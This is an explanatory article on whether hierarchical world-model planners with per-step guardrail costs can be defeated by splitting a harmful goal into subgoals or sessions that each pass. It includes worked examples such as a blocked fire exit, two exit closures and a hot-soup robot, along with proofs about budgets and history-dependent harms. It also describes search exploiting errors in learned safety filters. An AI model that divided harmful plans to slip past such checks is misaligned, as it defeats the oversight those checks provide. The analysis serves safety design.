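# Splitting harmful goals to pass per-step safety costs in hierarchical planners

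## How does a planner with safety costs at every level choose its actions?

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a planner is a program that chooses its actions by predicting their results. It uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It compares candidate plans by their cost, a number that is lower for better plans. The task cost measures how far a predicted state is from the goal. Some researchers want to add a guardrail cost, a separate, fixed term that gives unsafe predicted states a high cost or rules them out. They also want planners to be hierarchical, with an upper level that sets coarse subgoals and a lower level that finds the detailed actions to reach them, so that a long task becomes a series of short ones.

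If the guardrail cost applies to predicted states one at a time, dividing a task in this way might split a harmful goal into subgoals that each look acceptable. How serious this safety problem is depends on what the planner scores and when.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a prominent design of this kind in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He later co-founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop similar systems.

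### One planning episode

Take a car coming up to a bend too fast, a case that LeCun uses to explain why machines need world models. A perception module turns the sensor readings into a representation of the current state, s[0], which might hold the car's position and speed and the shape of the road. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, say holding the speed and turning the wheel. The world model predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as the starting point for the next, and so on up to the last state, s[T]. If the car is going too fast, the predicted states include a skid. A cost module then scores each predicted state and adds up the scores:

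F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The skid makes F large, so the actor revises the plan. Every module is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change in any action would affect F, and adjust all the actions to lower it. Where the choices are discrete, it can search through alternatives instead. The planner repeats prediction, scoring and revision until it finds a low-cost sequence, which here presumably begins with braking. The car carries out only the first action or the first few, then perceives the road again and makes a new plan. It also stores the states and their costs in a short-term memory.

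Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. The planning horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and it "recedes" because each new episode starts from the present and looks equally far forward. In LeCun's version, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost from data, whereas a control engineer would traditionally have written both by hand. He does not claim that the loop itself is new. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying things out. A planner with a known cost function can calculate the cost of an action without taking it. Much of the safety case for such systems rests on that property, since a dangerous plan can get a bad score before the agent acts.

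### What goes into the cost

LeCun builds the cost of a state from two parts, an intrinsic cost (IC) and a trainable cost, or critic (TC), each of them a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The intrinsic cost holds the agent's basic drives. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overloaded joints, dangerous heat or chemicals, and a low battery, as well as social terms, such as one that makes human pain unpleasant to the robot. He wants this part to stay fixed during training to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The critic, however, is trained to estimate future intrinsic cost from a given state, so the agent doesn't have to run the world model far into the future. It can also represent the current subgoal.

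The critic learns from past states and later intrinsic costs stored in the agent's memory, using each state to predict the cost that followed. It can therefore predict danger beyond the planning horizon, but it cannot learn about a harm that no intrinsic cost term responds to.

The sum F also starts at the next predicted state, so when the car replans, the total excludes the costs of the steps it has already taken. LeCun's 2022 design stores those costs in memory and uses them to train the critic. The design would also let a designer feed some of that history back into the state representation, but the formula doesn't require it.

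The intrinsic cost is called "immutable", but the weights u and v can change. The configurator, a module that prepares the others for each task, can adjust these weights so that the agent attends to different subgoals at different times. A fixed term with a weight close to zero has almost no effect on the plan. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails", and he prefers to leave flexible adjustment to the critic. In his paper, the configurator can still reweight the intrinsic terms, and there is no stated lower limit for the weight of a safety term.

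### Planning at several levels

Detailed predictions of the world work only over short periods. A driver can predict where the car will be in three seconds and roughly when it will reach its destination, but not every lane change in between. LeCun therefore proposes stacking world models, with a lower one that predicts detailed states a short way ahead and an upper one that predicts less detailed states further ahead.

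His usual example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the upper level, the task cost is the distance to Paris, and the upper world model predicts a coarse state, being at the airport, that would help reduce it. This state becomes the subgoal of the level below, whose own cost is the distance to the airport. The lower level looks for actions that reduce that distance, such as going down to the street and taking a taxi. Further levels could divide the walk to the street into standing up, reaching the door and opening it, and so on down to the control of single muscles. The planner represents unknowns, such as the traffic or the choice of airline, as extra variables and can try different values for them.

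LeCun's 2022 paper illustrates the procedure with two levels. The upper level infers two abstract actions that minimise a cost on its final predicted state. LeCun describes these actions as conditions that the lower-level states must satisfy for the upper level's prediction to come true. At the lower level, two more costs measure how well the states at the second and fourth steps satisfy those conditions, and the planner finds four concrete actions that minimise these costs. The upper level chooses its actions before the lower level starts, which LeCun calls greedy. He would prefer to optimise both levels together. He leaves open how an agent could learn to break a complex task into achievable subgoals.

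That diagram contains one cost for the task and two for the subgoals, none of which measures danger. The general definition of C would let a designer include intrinsic safety terms at either level, but the paper does not show them in the diagram or discuss what a safety term at the upper level would look like.

### The claim that guardrails ensure safety

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a later talk at Harvard University, LeCun (2024) separated a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". His diagram of ordinary, one-level planning attaches the task cost to the final predicted state and a separate guardrail cost to each predicted state along the way. Each guardrail cost is therefore a per-step check, meaning a safety test applied to one predicted state at a time. In the accompanying text,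 he describes the guardrail costs as "applied to entire state trajectory", which on its own could also mean a single judgement on the whole sequence.

The Harvard slides on hierarchical planning redraw the trip to Paris with guardrail costs at both levels and include the line "Guardrail objectives ensure safety at every level". LeCun (2026) used the same picture two years later in *World Models*, a talk at Brown University. Neither set of slides gives a formula or an example for a guardrail, so a reader cannot tell what the upper-level guardrail for the trip would test.

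The claim rests on a contrast between how planners and large language models are made safe. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike large language models, which rely on fine-tuning, a further round of training on desired behaviour. A language model produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. In the Harvard slides' model, each token has some probability e of leading out of the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. This formula relies on the strong assumption that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. A planner acts only on sequences it has already searched and scored, and every score includes the guardrails. Responding to fellow neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's call for "maternal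 instincts" in AI, LeCun proposed hardwiring the limits into the architecture, so that an AI system could act only to complete the objectives people set for it, "subject to guardrails", as Crest Africa quotes him.

In 2025, LeCun discussed the idea in public with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to Digital Watch's report of the session, *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that objectives and guardrails would make AI systems "safe by construction", much as engineering makes jetliners safe, and that harm would be about as likely as a jetliner accident. Thompson objected that aviation is heavily regulated and AI hardly at all. According to the same report, LeCun conceded that designing objectives and guardrails that keep a system from intrinsically dangerous acts is "not a solved problem". This narrows his claim considerably. The architecture provides a place to put safety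 terms and a procedure that consults them, but whether it is safe by construction depends on whether those terms capture the harms that matter.

The argument also doesn't cover actions that the agent takes without planning. Full planning is slow, so in the 2022 design the agent trains a fast, reactive policy to imitate plans it has already worked out, and can then act from that policy alone. LeCun calls this Mode-1, and planning Mode-2. In Mode-1 the agent chooses its action without using the world model or the cost, so no guardrail scores the action beforehand. Any safety in the reactive policy comes from imitation, which is close to the fine-tuning that he criticises in language models. His Brown lecture emphasises planning and presents it as the way AMI Labs' systems work, which would leave fewer actions unchecked in practice.

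### Constraints and penalties

"Ensure" is a strong word, and whether it fits depends on how the guardrail cost enters the decision. A designer can treat it as a hard constraint, so that the planner discards every plan that breaks it, or as a penalty, which the planner adds to the task cost and weighs against it. Suppose the lower level of the Paris planner is comparing two taxi rides to the airport:

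The planner adds each action's task cost to its guardrail cost and chooses the action with the lowest total. For example, keeping to the speed limit has a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 0, for a total of 10. Breaking the speed limit has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5, for a total of 7, so the planner breaks it.

With a penalty, the planner breaks the speed limit, because the faster ride's total cost of 7 is less than the slower ride's 10. With a hard constraint that the guardrail cost must be zero, it never considers the faster ride, however much time it would save. Raising the weight on the penalty helps, but a large enough task gain can outweigh the penalty at any finite weight. In this example, the planner chooses the slower ride at any weight above 1.6, but if a missed flight raised that ride's task cost to 100, the weight would have to exceed 19.6.

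Hard constraints can leave the planner with no permitted plan, and someone must then decide what it does instead. They also fit badly with gradient-based planning, which works best when costs change smoothly. LeCun notes that abrupt jumps in cost may call for other search methods.

In the Harvard slides, a planner facing uncertainty can plan for either the average case or the worst case. A planner that plans for the average case may accept a small chance of reaching a very unsafe state, even if it would reject a plan that was certain to reach it.

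LeCun describes guardrails sometimes as penalties and sometimes as hard constraints. The 2022 formulas add the intrinsic terms to everything else in a weighted sum, which makes them penalties. In the Harvard slides, the planner likewise finds the actions that minimise the objectives. At Brown he said that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", and AMI Labs' statement of purpose, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails", which is how mathematicians introduce a constraint. The Brown diagrams nevertheless show the guardrails as costs. His vocabulary may partly explain the inconsistency, since the 2022 paper uses "constraint satisfaction" and "energy minimization" almost interchangeably. The difference matters a lot for safety, because penalties only make unsafe states less attractive. In a hierarchy, the trade-off recurs at every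 level, because the lower level weighs its guardrail against the subgoal it has received. Only hard constraints justify the word "ensure", and only for states that the guardrail recognises as unsafe.

### What researchers have built

Working planners of this type now exist, though their tasks are modest. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a planner with two world models that share a latent space, a learned numerical code for describing states. The upper model predicts over longer stretches of time. Its actions are "macro-actions", short codes that a trained encoder produces by compressing runs of ordinary movements. The planner encodes an image of the goal, samples many sequences of macro-actions, keeps those whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, samples again around them, and repeats. The first predicted state of the best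 sequence becomes the subgoal. The lower level searches in the same way for ordinary movements that reach the subgoal and carries out the first one. Then both levels replan.

The researchers tested the method on a real Franka robot arm, on Push-T (a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position) and on simulated mazes with layouts that were not in the model's training data. For each task, they compared the method with a planner that used the same kind of lower-level model but no upper level.

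| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 9–12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
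| Maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

The one-level planner had a 0% success rate with the cup and the box because it looks only at the distance to the goal image. To place an object, the arm must first reach for it, which for a while takes the arm further from the goal image, so the planner gets stuck. When the researchers gave it a hand-made picture of the halfway point, its success rate rose to 80% for both objects. The world model was already good enough, but the planner lacked a subgoal. Good subgoals let a planner pass through states that would score badly against the final goal alone.

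*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-authored, describes a second system, whose upper level doesn't use macro-actions. Instead, a diffusion model, the kind of network that turns random noise into images, turns noise into states that the agent could reach within a set number of steps. The planner searches for noise that produces a good chain of subgoals, and the lower level works out how to get from each subgoal to the next. In tests that gave the planner the state directly rather than through a camera, it succeeded in 99% of medium-sized mazes and 100% of trials in an environment called Wall, against 97% and 88% for a one-level planner. On Push-T with random goals, it succeeded 77% of the time, against 21% for the one-level planner.

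Zhou and colleagues also ran the April system on Push-T from camera images. Their planner was slightly worse than the April system with the goal 25 steps away (90% against 96%) and clearly better at 75 steps (50% against 14%). That 14% is far below the 61% in the table above for the same nominal distance, so the size of the advantage depends on which group's run of the April system is more reliable.

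Neither planner includes a guardrail cost. In the April system, the upper level minimises only the distance to the goal, and the lower level only the distance to the subgoal. Its closest equivalent to a guardrail is a hard limit that excludes macro-actions outside the range common in training, because the upper model's predictions are less reliable there. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for unusual noise values for much the same reason. A comparison table in the April paper lists an earlier hierarchical method with safety terms, "Safe HMPC", but it relies on equations of motion written by engineers and a structured description of the state, whereas the new planners learn from raw images. LeCun's claim about guardrails at every level therefore remains untested in the two systems closest to his design.

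Zhou and colleagues explain their penalty by describing planning as "fundamentally adversarial", because a powerful search will find and exploit errors in a learned world model, for example by planning a jump between two states that no real movement connects. Guardrail costs are computed from the same model's predictions, so the search could also find plans that score as safe only because the model has mispredicted where they lead.

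## Can every step pass a safety check while the whole plan does harm?

In the simplest case, a planner has a single level and applies its guardrail to every predicted state. It can approve every step of a harmful plan only if the harm doesn't appear in any predicted state or the guardrail fails to recognise it there. Otherwise, the guardrail detects the harm however the plan is divided.

### When splitting cannot work

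Suppose that four conditions hold:

- The planner's representation of a state shows whether that state is harmful.
- The guardrail forbids every harmful state, as a hard constraint.
- The world model predicts every state correctly.
- The harmful state lies within the planning horizon.

If the planner predicts every harmful state a plan would reach, and the guardrail rejects every plan that contains such a state, then no plan that reaches a harmful state can pass, however the planner divides it.

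This argument holds whether the planner reaches s[t] in one action or forty, directly or through a series of innocent-looking subgoals, because the final state is the same. Spreading the actions over several planning episodes doesn't avoid the check either. Each episode starts from the current state of the world, which includes the results of everything the agent has done so far. One episode must therefore contain the action that produces the harmful state, and that episode fails the check.

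If any of the four conditions fails, a harmful plan may pass. Some of these failures have little to do with splitting the plan. If a camera cannot detect a hazard, for example, the guardrail also passes the whole plan. Splitting matters most when the check measures only how much each step changes, adds up costs over a limited period, looks only a short way ahead, or has no record of what happened earlier.

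### A blocked fire exit

Suppose a robot stores boxes in a corridor that also serves as a fire exit. The corridor has 200 cm of clear width, people need 90 cm to get out, and each box takes up 20 cm. Six boxes leave 80 cm, which is too narrow, although no single box would block the exit.

| Boxes placed | Narrowing from the latest box | Total narrowing | Clear width left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm | 20 cm | 180 cm |
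| 2 | 20 cm | 40 cm | 160 cm |
| 3 | 20 cm | 60 cm | 140 cm |
| 4 | 20 cm | 80 cm | 120 cm |
| 5 | 20 cm | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| 6 | 20 cm | 120 cm | 80 cm |

A designer might forbid any action that narrows the corridor by more than 50 cm. That would stop the robot from parking a large cabinet there, but it would allow all six boxes, because each one narrows the corridor by only 20 cm. A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem, because any limit below 20 cm forbids even the first box, and any other limit allows all six.

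A per-step check on the corridor's clear width works because it tests the quantity that matters. It passes the fifth box, which leaves 100 cm, and rejects the sixth, which would leave 80 cm. It also works if the robot comes back a week later, because the boxes already there still reduce the measured width.

The designer could instead set a budget of 110 cm for the total narrowing, which is the 200 cm available minus the 90 cm that people need. This also stops the sixth box, which would bring the total to 120 cm. However, if the total resets after each session, the robot can place three boxes in the morning and three in the afternoon. Each session uses 60 cm, so both pass, and the corridor ends up 80 cm wide. A budget can also be too strict. If someone removes two boxes between the sessions, placing all six would leave 120 cm clear, but a total that counts only narrowing would still reach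 120 cm, so the robot couldn't place the last box.

All three rules limit how far the robot may obstruct the corridor, and a brief description of the system might not distinguish them. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against treating different kinds of safety limit as interchangeable. A limit on expected total cost, for instance, restricts an average over many runs, so a planner can respect it and still allow a few severe violations. A per-step rule instead restricts what may happen at any one moment.

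### How the four conditions fail in practice

The clear-width check requires the planner to have a value for the clear width. Planners that learn from camera images don't start with such quantities. They compress each observation into a latent, a short numerical code, and the guardrail has to work from that code.

Sometimes the sensors don't detect the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes tests of a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter, a program that overrides unsafe actions, used a learned world model to decide when to lift the pan. With only a colour camera, the filter let the wax overheat in 85% of trials, but with an infrared camera as well, it prevented overheating in all 20. The wax often looks much the same just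 below and just above the limit, so no rule applied to the colour images could have been reliable.

In other cases the sensors record the hazard, but the encoder, the part of the model that produces the latent, discards that information. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model to steer a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. They then made 600 pairs of scenes in which the block was visible in the images. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

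If the two latents had been identical, no rule based on the latent and the action could have fixed this, because it would give the same answer for the same action in both scenes. In the experiment, they were almost identical. Using a separate encoder trained only on examples of safe and unsafe actions helped. A filter based on it judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. Adding the same safety examples to the world model's own training raised the figure only to 10%. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

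A world model can lose safety information even when its training succeeds. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies the type of model that LeCun recommends, which learns to predict the next latent instead of the next image. The paper focuses on unstable modes, in which a small disturbance keeps growing unless the controller corrects it, as when a balanced pole starts to tilt. It proves that, for some simple (linear) systems, training can reach its best possible score with an encoder that discards every unstable mode. The remaining quantities predict one another perfectly, so the training score doesn't show that anything is missing. A guardrail that relies on such a latent could therefore fail to detect that the pole is falling.

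Toso and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to infer the actions in a sequence from its first and last latents. This makes the encoder keep information about whatever the actions can affect. Mootz and colleagues' world model was already trained this way, but its latent still left out the block, presumably because the ball couldn't move it. A planner's latent therefore needs to include hazards the planner can run into but not affect, as well as the things it can control.

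In an earlier paper, *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Mootz and two co-authors show that a guarantee about an incomplete latent can still carry over to the real world if it includes a large enough safety margin. The margin has to cover the least safe of the real states that share a latent. If one of those states is far more dangerous than the others, the filter has to refuse them all.

The guardrail must also forbid every harmful state. Wang and colleagues discuss three studies of safe planning and note that the studies' results hold for the safety costs the researchers specified, which may not include every hazard. Learned guardrails also make mistakes. Mootz and colleagues set their filters to accept an unsafe action at most 2% of the time. At a 2% rate, if the errors were independent, a planner that proposed 50 unsafe actions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.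 The 2% bound is for random actions like those in the test data. A planner's search could find the unsafe actions a filter accepts more often than random sampling would, just as it can exploit errors in a world model. Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Accurate prediction is a separate problem from accurate perception. In Kim and colleagues' other experiment, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might hold rice or nothing. The camera could detect a spill but not whether one was coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-based model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Adding a touch sensor reduced this to one sequence.

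Replanning corrects some prediction errors. Suppose each box takes up 25 cm of the corridor's width, but the world model assumes 20 cm. A single plan for five boxes predicts 100 cm of clear width but leaves 75 cm. A planner that measures the corridor after every box finds 100 cm left after four, predicts 80 cm after the fifth, and stops before placing it.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies a similar idea to moving robots. In one simulation, a car crosses a slippery patch where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the world model's training data. Existing safety filters let it hit an obstacle. One of them treated disagreement among several predictions as a warning sign, but the predictions were all wrong in the same way, so disagreement stayed low. The paper's filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. After a large error, it considers a wider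 range of possible next states and judges the action by the worst of them. In this test, it steered the car away in time. The method needs some errors to appear before the danger does, so it offers little protection when the first bad prediction is also the harmful one.

### Harm beyond the horizon

A short planning horizon makes splitting possible, because each of several short plans can look safe when one long plan would not. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the planner checks only the next two seconds, each check covers 40 metres at that speed. Every plan to keep going passes until the wall is 40 metres away. The guardrail then rejects that plan, but it is too late to stop, and even with full braking the car hits the wall at about 9 metres per second.

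LeCun's critic, which estimates future cost, is one response to this problem. Cao and Bansal's filter uses a more specific estimate, a value function V that satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

Here l(s) is a safety margin that is negative if the state s is already a failure, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. V(s) is the worst margin the agent will meet even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. A guardrail that tests V would stop the car before it came within 50 metres of the wall at full speed, while one that tests only l would not act until a collision was predicted. But Cao and Bansal learn V from the world model, so the model's errors carry over to V.

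Mootz and colleagues instead test whether a state is recoverable, meaning that a fixed backup policy, such as braking, would avoid failure for a set number of steps and end in a condition that it can safely maintain. They prove that the backup action always leads from one recoverable state to another. A planner can therefore stay safe indefinitely if it accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states and otherwise uses the backup. The check must cover the recovery, which is five seconds of braking for the car, but it need not cover the whole journey.

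This result works well for collisions because a stationary car is usually safe. It is less useful for a process that continues after the agent stops acting, since there may be no safe state to return to. It also assumes that failure depends only on the current state, but some harms depend on how that state came about.

### Two events that are harmful only together

Suppose a building has two fire exits. Let A be closing the east exit for repairs and B be closing the west exit. Either closure alone is harmless because people can use the other exit, and so is closing the same exit twice in a day. If A and B happen on the same day, there is no way out.

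A planner whose state records which exits are closed can forbid the state with both closed, and then the earlier proof applies. But if the state contains only the robot's position and current task, the state just after B is the same whether or not A happened that morning. The harm is then history-dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier events and cannot be read from the current state as the planner represents it.

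A running total might seem to solve this, as it did in the corridor. Give each event a fixed cost, c(A) or c(B), and allow a plan only if its total cost is no more than a budget D. To allow AA and BB, the costs must satisfy

2c(A) ≤ D and 2c(B) ≤ D

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives

c(A) + c(B) ≤ D

The left-hand side is the cost of AB, so AB also passes. No choice of fixed costs and budget can block AB while allowing AA and BB. For example, with a cost of 5 for each event and a budget of 10, all three plans pass. Raising the cost of B to 6 blocks AB, with a total cost of 11, but also blocks BB, with a total cost of 12.

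Using several budgets at once doesn't help. A designer could give each event separate costs for inconvenience, risk and expense, each with its own limit. The same argument applies to each limit, so a plan like AB stays within all of them.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves a more general result about policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A set of additive limits can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones exactly when no unacceptable policy is a weighted average of acceptable ones. The same reasoning explains the two exits. AA contains two A's and no B's, and BB contains the reverse, so their average is one of each, which is AB. With fixed costs, AB therefore satisfies any limit that both AA and BB satisfy.

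Miura's result also shows a way around the obstacle. If costs may vary with the state or the step, AB is no longer an average of the other two plans. Suppose A costs 1 at step one, B costs 1 at step two, everything else is free, and the budget is 1. AA and BB each cost 1 and pass, while AB costs 2 and fails. The reverse order, BA, costs nothing, so ruling it out takes a second budget with the costs swapped. A ten-step plan would need at most 90 budgets, one for each ordered pair of steps. These budgets are a clumsy form of memory, since they track which event happened at which step. They stop working if the step count restarts between the two events.

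Making the cost of B depend on whether A has happened is much simpler. Suppose B has a cost of 0 if A has not happened and 1 if it has, A's cost depends on B in the same way, and the budget is 0. AA and BB then have a total cost of 0, and AB has a total cost of 1. The impossibility proof no longer applies because it relies on B having the same cost in AB as in BB.

In the table below, the first three checks use a fixed cost of 5 for each event.

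| Plan | Harmful? | Per-step limit of 5 | Running total, budget 10 | Running total, budget 9 | History-aware check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B | No | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AA | No | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| BB | No | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| AB | Yes | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

The budget of 9 prevents the harm only by forbidding every plan with two events. A designer might accept that if closures are rare, but a budget this strict would soon halt a system that performs thousands of ordinary actions. A running total records how much cost has built up, but not which events caused it.

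### What the state has to remember

A cost is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action. LeCun's total cost is a sum of such terms. A history-dependent cost can give the same state and action different scores, depending on what came before.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar limit in reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction, as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state contains only the agent's position, no Markovian reward can make the four single-direction policies better than all the others. As with AA, BB and AB, repetition is acceptable and mixing is not.

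Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, they found some sets that no Markovian reward could express, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed examples. However, their theorems concern which policies earn the most reward, while a safety budget only has to keep plans under a limit. The theorems therefore support the comparison with AB but do not prove the result about it.

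These limits depend on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' result concerns rewards that are Markovian with respect to the environment's own state space. If the grid agent's state also included the direction of its first move, a reward could penalise any later move in a different direction. In the building, the state could include an extra entry for each exit, showing whether the robot has closed it that day, and a per-step check could then forbid closing B after A. Adding a record of the past in this way is called state augmentation. It lets a check detect the harm from the state again, and if the other three conditions hold, splitting the goal cannot get the harm past the checks.

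Whether harm is Markovian or history-dependent therefore depends on the representation used. Past events often leave physical traces, such as a closed door or a box in a corridor. A planner has trouble recognizing harm when its sensors miss those traces, its encoder drops them, or the relevant event left no lasting trace.

Recording the full history would cover all such cases, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten kinds of event and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markovian rewards. Additive, Markovian costs also make planning easier because, as LeCun notes, they allow dynamic programming, which finds the best way to continue from each state once and reuses the answer however the agent got there. This works only if the state contains everything the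 cost depends on, and each yes-or-no entry in the record can double the number of states to consider.

A designer who knows which combinations are dangerous can keep a much shorter record. Ten yes-or-no entries are enough to record which of ten kinds of event have happened, so a per-step check can cover all 45 possible pairs. Someone still has to decide which pairs to forbid and whether their order or timing matters. Automata and temporal logic can express such rules formally.

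Another approach is to learn from examples what to remember. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) describes a safety model trained on whole sequences labelled safe or unsafe. The model keeps a summary of the past and updates it after every action, and the agent uses the summary to choose its next action. An agent that saw only the current state could not fully comply with the constraint. With this approach, nobody has to list dangerous combinations by hand, but the model still needs labelled examples, and there may be few or none for a combination that nobody has thought of as harmful.

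## When do checks at each level fail to cover the plan as a whole?

A hierarchical planner acts on the world only through its lowest level. If that level represents, predicts and forbids every harmful state, dividing a goal into subgoals doesn't let harmful plans through, for the same reason as in a single-level planner. But the lowest level usually plans only a short way ahead, so designers rely on the upper level, which describes the world more coarsely, for everything further off. A harm that develops slowly and depends on a small detail can therefore escape both levels' guardrails, because it lies beyond the lower level's horizon and the upper level's state leaves out the detail.

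Robotics and classical planning have partial fixes for this problem, most of which predate current learned planners. Each has drawbacks, and some work only in combination.

### Details missing from the upper level

For example, a hotel robot might have to carry a pot of hot soup from the kitchen to the hall and then out to the terrace. Its lower level tracks its exact position and the people nearby. Its upper level records only which room the robot is in and whether it still has the soup. The main danger is scalding someone, so the designer allows the robot to spend at most 20 seconds of the whole trip within a metre of a person. The upper level cannot calculate this time from its own states, because "in the hall with the soup" is the same state whether the hall is empty or full.

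Detail can also disappear when both levels use the same kind of latent, as in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower model takes up to 16 steps and the upper model takes one. On recorded robot-arm movements, the lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. The paper attributes most of the arm's remaining failures to imprecise perception, such as errors in judging depth, and to near misses. It suggests that coarse subgoals lose details that the lower level needs. An upper-level guardrail in such a system would have to use the same imprecise predictions.

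One repair is to give each high-level action a bound on the safety cost of carrying it out, so that the upper level doesn't have to represent the detail. Such bounds can come from "angelic semantics", a way of describing high-level actions that Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed in 2007. A high-level action such as "take the soup to the hall" stands for a set of detailed plans, and its description is the set of states that at least one of those plans can reach. The semantics is called angelic because the agent itself will later choose the plan that suits it best. If an opponent were choosing, the planner would have to assume the least favourable plan.

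Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, apply this idea to costs. For each starting state s in a region S, let c(s) be the cost of the cheapest detailed plan that completes the action. Then

L = the smallest c(s) for any s in S

U = the largest c(s) for any s in S

L is an optimistic bound and U a pessimistic one. On its best route to the hall, the robot spends 2 seconds near people if it starts at the counter by the service door, and 4 seconds if it starts at the stove at the far end. The upper level doesn't record where in the kitchen the robot is, so it can only place this time between L = 2 and U = 4 seconds.

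| Upper-level action | Optimistic bound (L) | Pessimistic bound (U) | Worst route available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 2 s | 4 s | 30 s |
| Hall to terrace | 5 s | 8 s | 40 s |
| Whole trip | 7 s | 12 s | 70 s |

The pessimistic bounds add up in this way only if the robot can start the second action from every place where the first might end. Otherwise, it might end up in a corner of the hall from which it can't reach the terrace.

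With a limit of 5 seconds, the planner could reject the trip at once, because even the optimistic total is 7. With the actual limit of 20, some acceptable route must exist, because the pessimistic total is 12. A limit of 10 falls between the two totals, so the planner would have to replace one of the actions with more specific ones, whose bounds are usually tighter. Vega-Brown and Roy use this method to search faster. They report near-optimal plans in problems with about 10¹³ states, including one in which a robot must press switches in the right order to open a series of doors.

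Even the pessimistic bound, U, can be too low for a guardrail, because it assumes that the robot takes the lowest-cost route from the worst starting point. The hotel robot's lower level might instead choose its route by travel time, and the quickest way to the hall might lead through a crowded restaurant. A guardrail that compared 12 with 20 would then approve a trip that could take 70 seconds near people. To be safe, the upper level must use the highest cost over every route that the lower level might choose, which is given in the last column of the table.

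That bound is often so high that it forbids useful work. Almost any errand can be carried out in some terrible way, and a worst case of 70 seconds rules out delivering the soup at all. Somebody also has to find the bounds. Vega-Brown and Roy derived theirs from the geometry of each problem, and they require that the planner lose no detailed plan when it breaks an action down. A worst-case bound calculated from a description doesn't cover routes missing from that description.

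### The route between two subgoals

The worst case for the soup is so bad because the subgoal "be in the hall" doesn't specify a route. Subgoals don't specify a route in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* either, where the lower level's cost depends only on how close its plan ends to the subgoal. Two routes that end in the same place have the same cost, even if the agent knocks over a glass on one of them.

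A designer can make worst-case bounds usable by restricting the lower level's choices, for example by making the route part of the subgoal. If the robot must reach the hall through the service corridor, its worst case might fall from 30 seconds to 6, and a similar rule for the second leg might bring 40 down to 11. The worst total would then be 17 seconds, and the upper level could approve the trip without representing any people.

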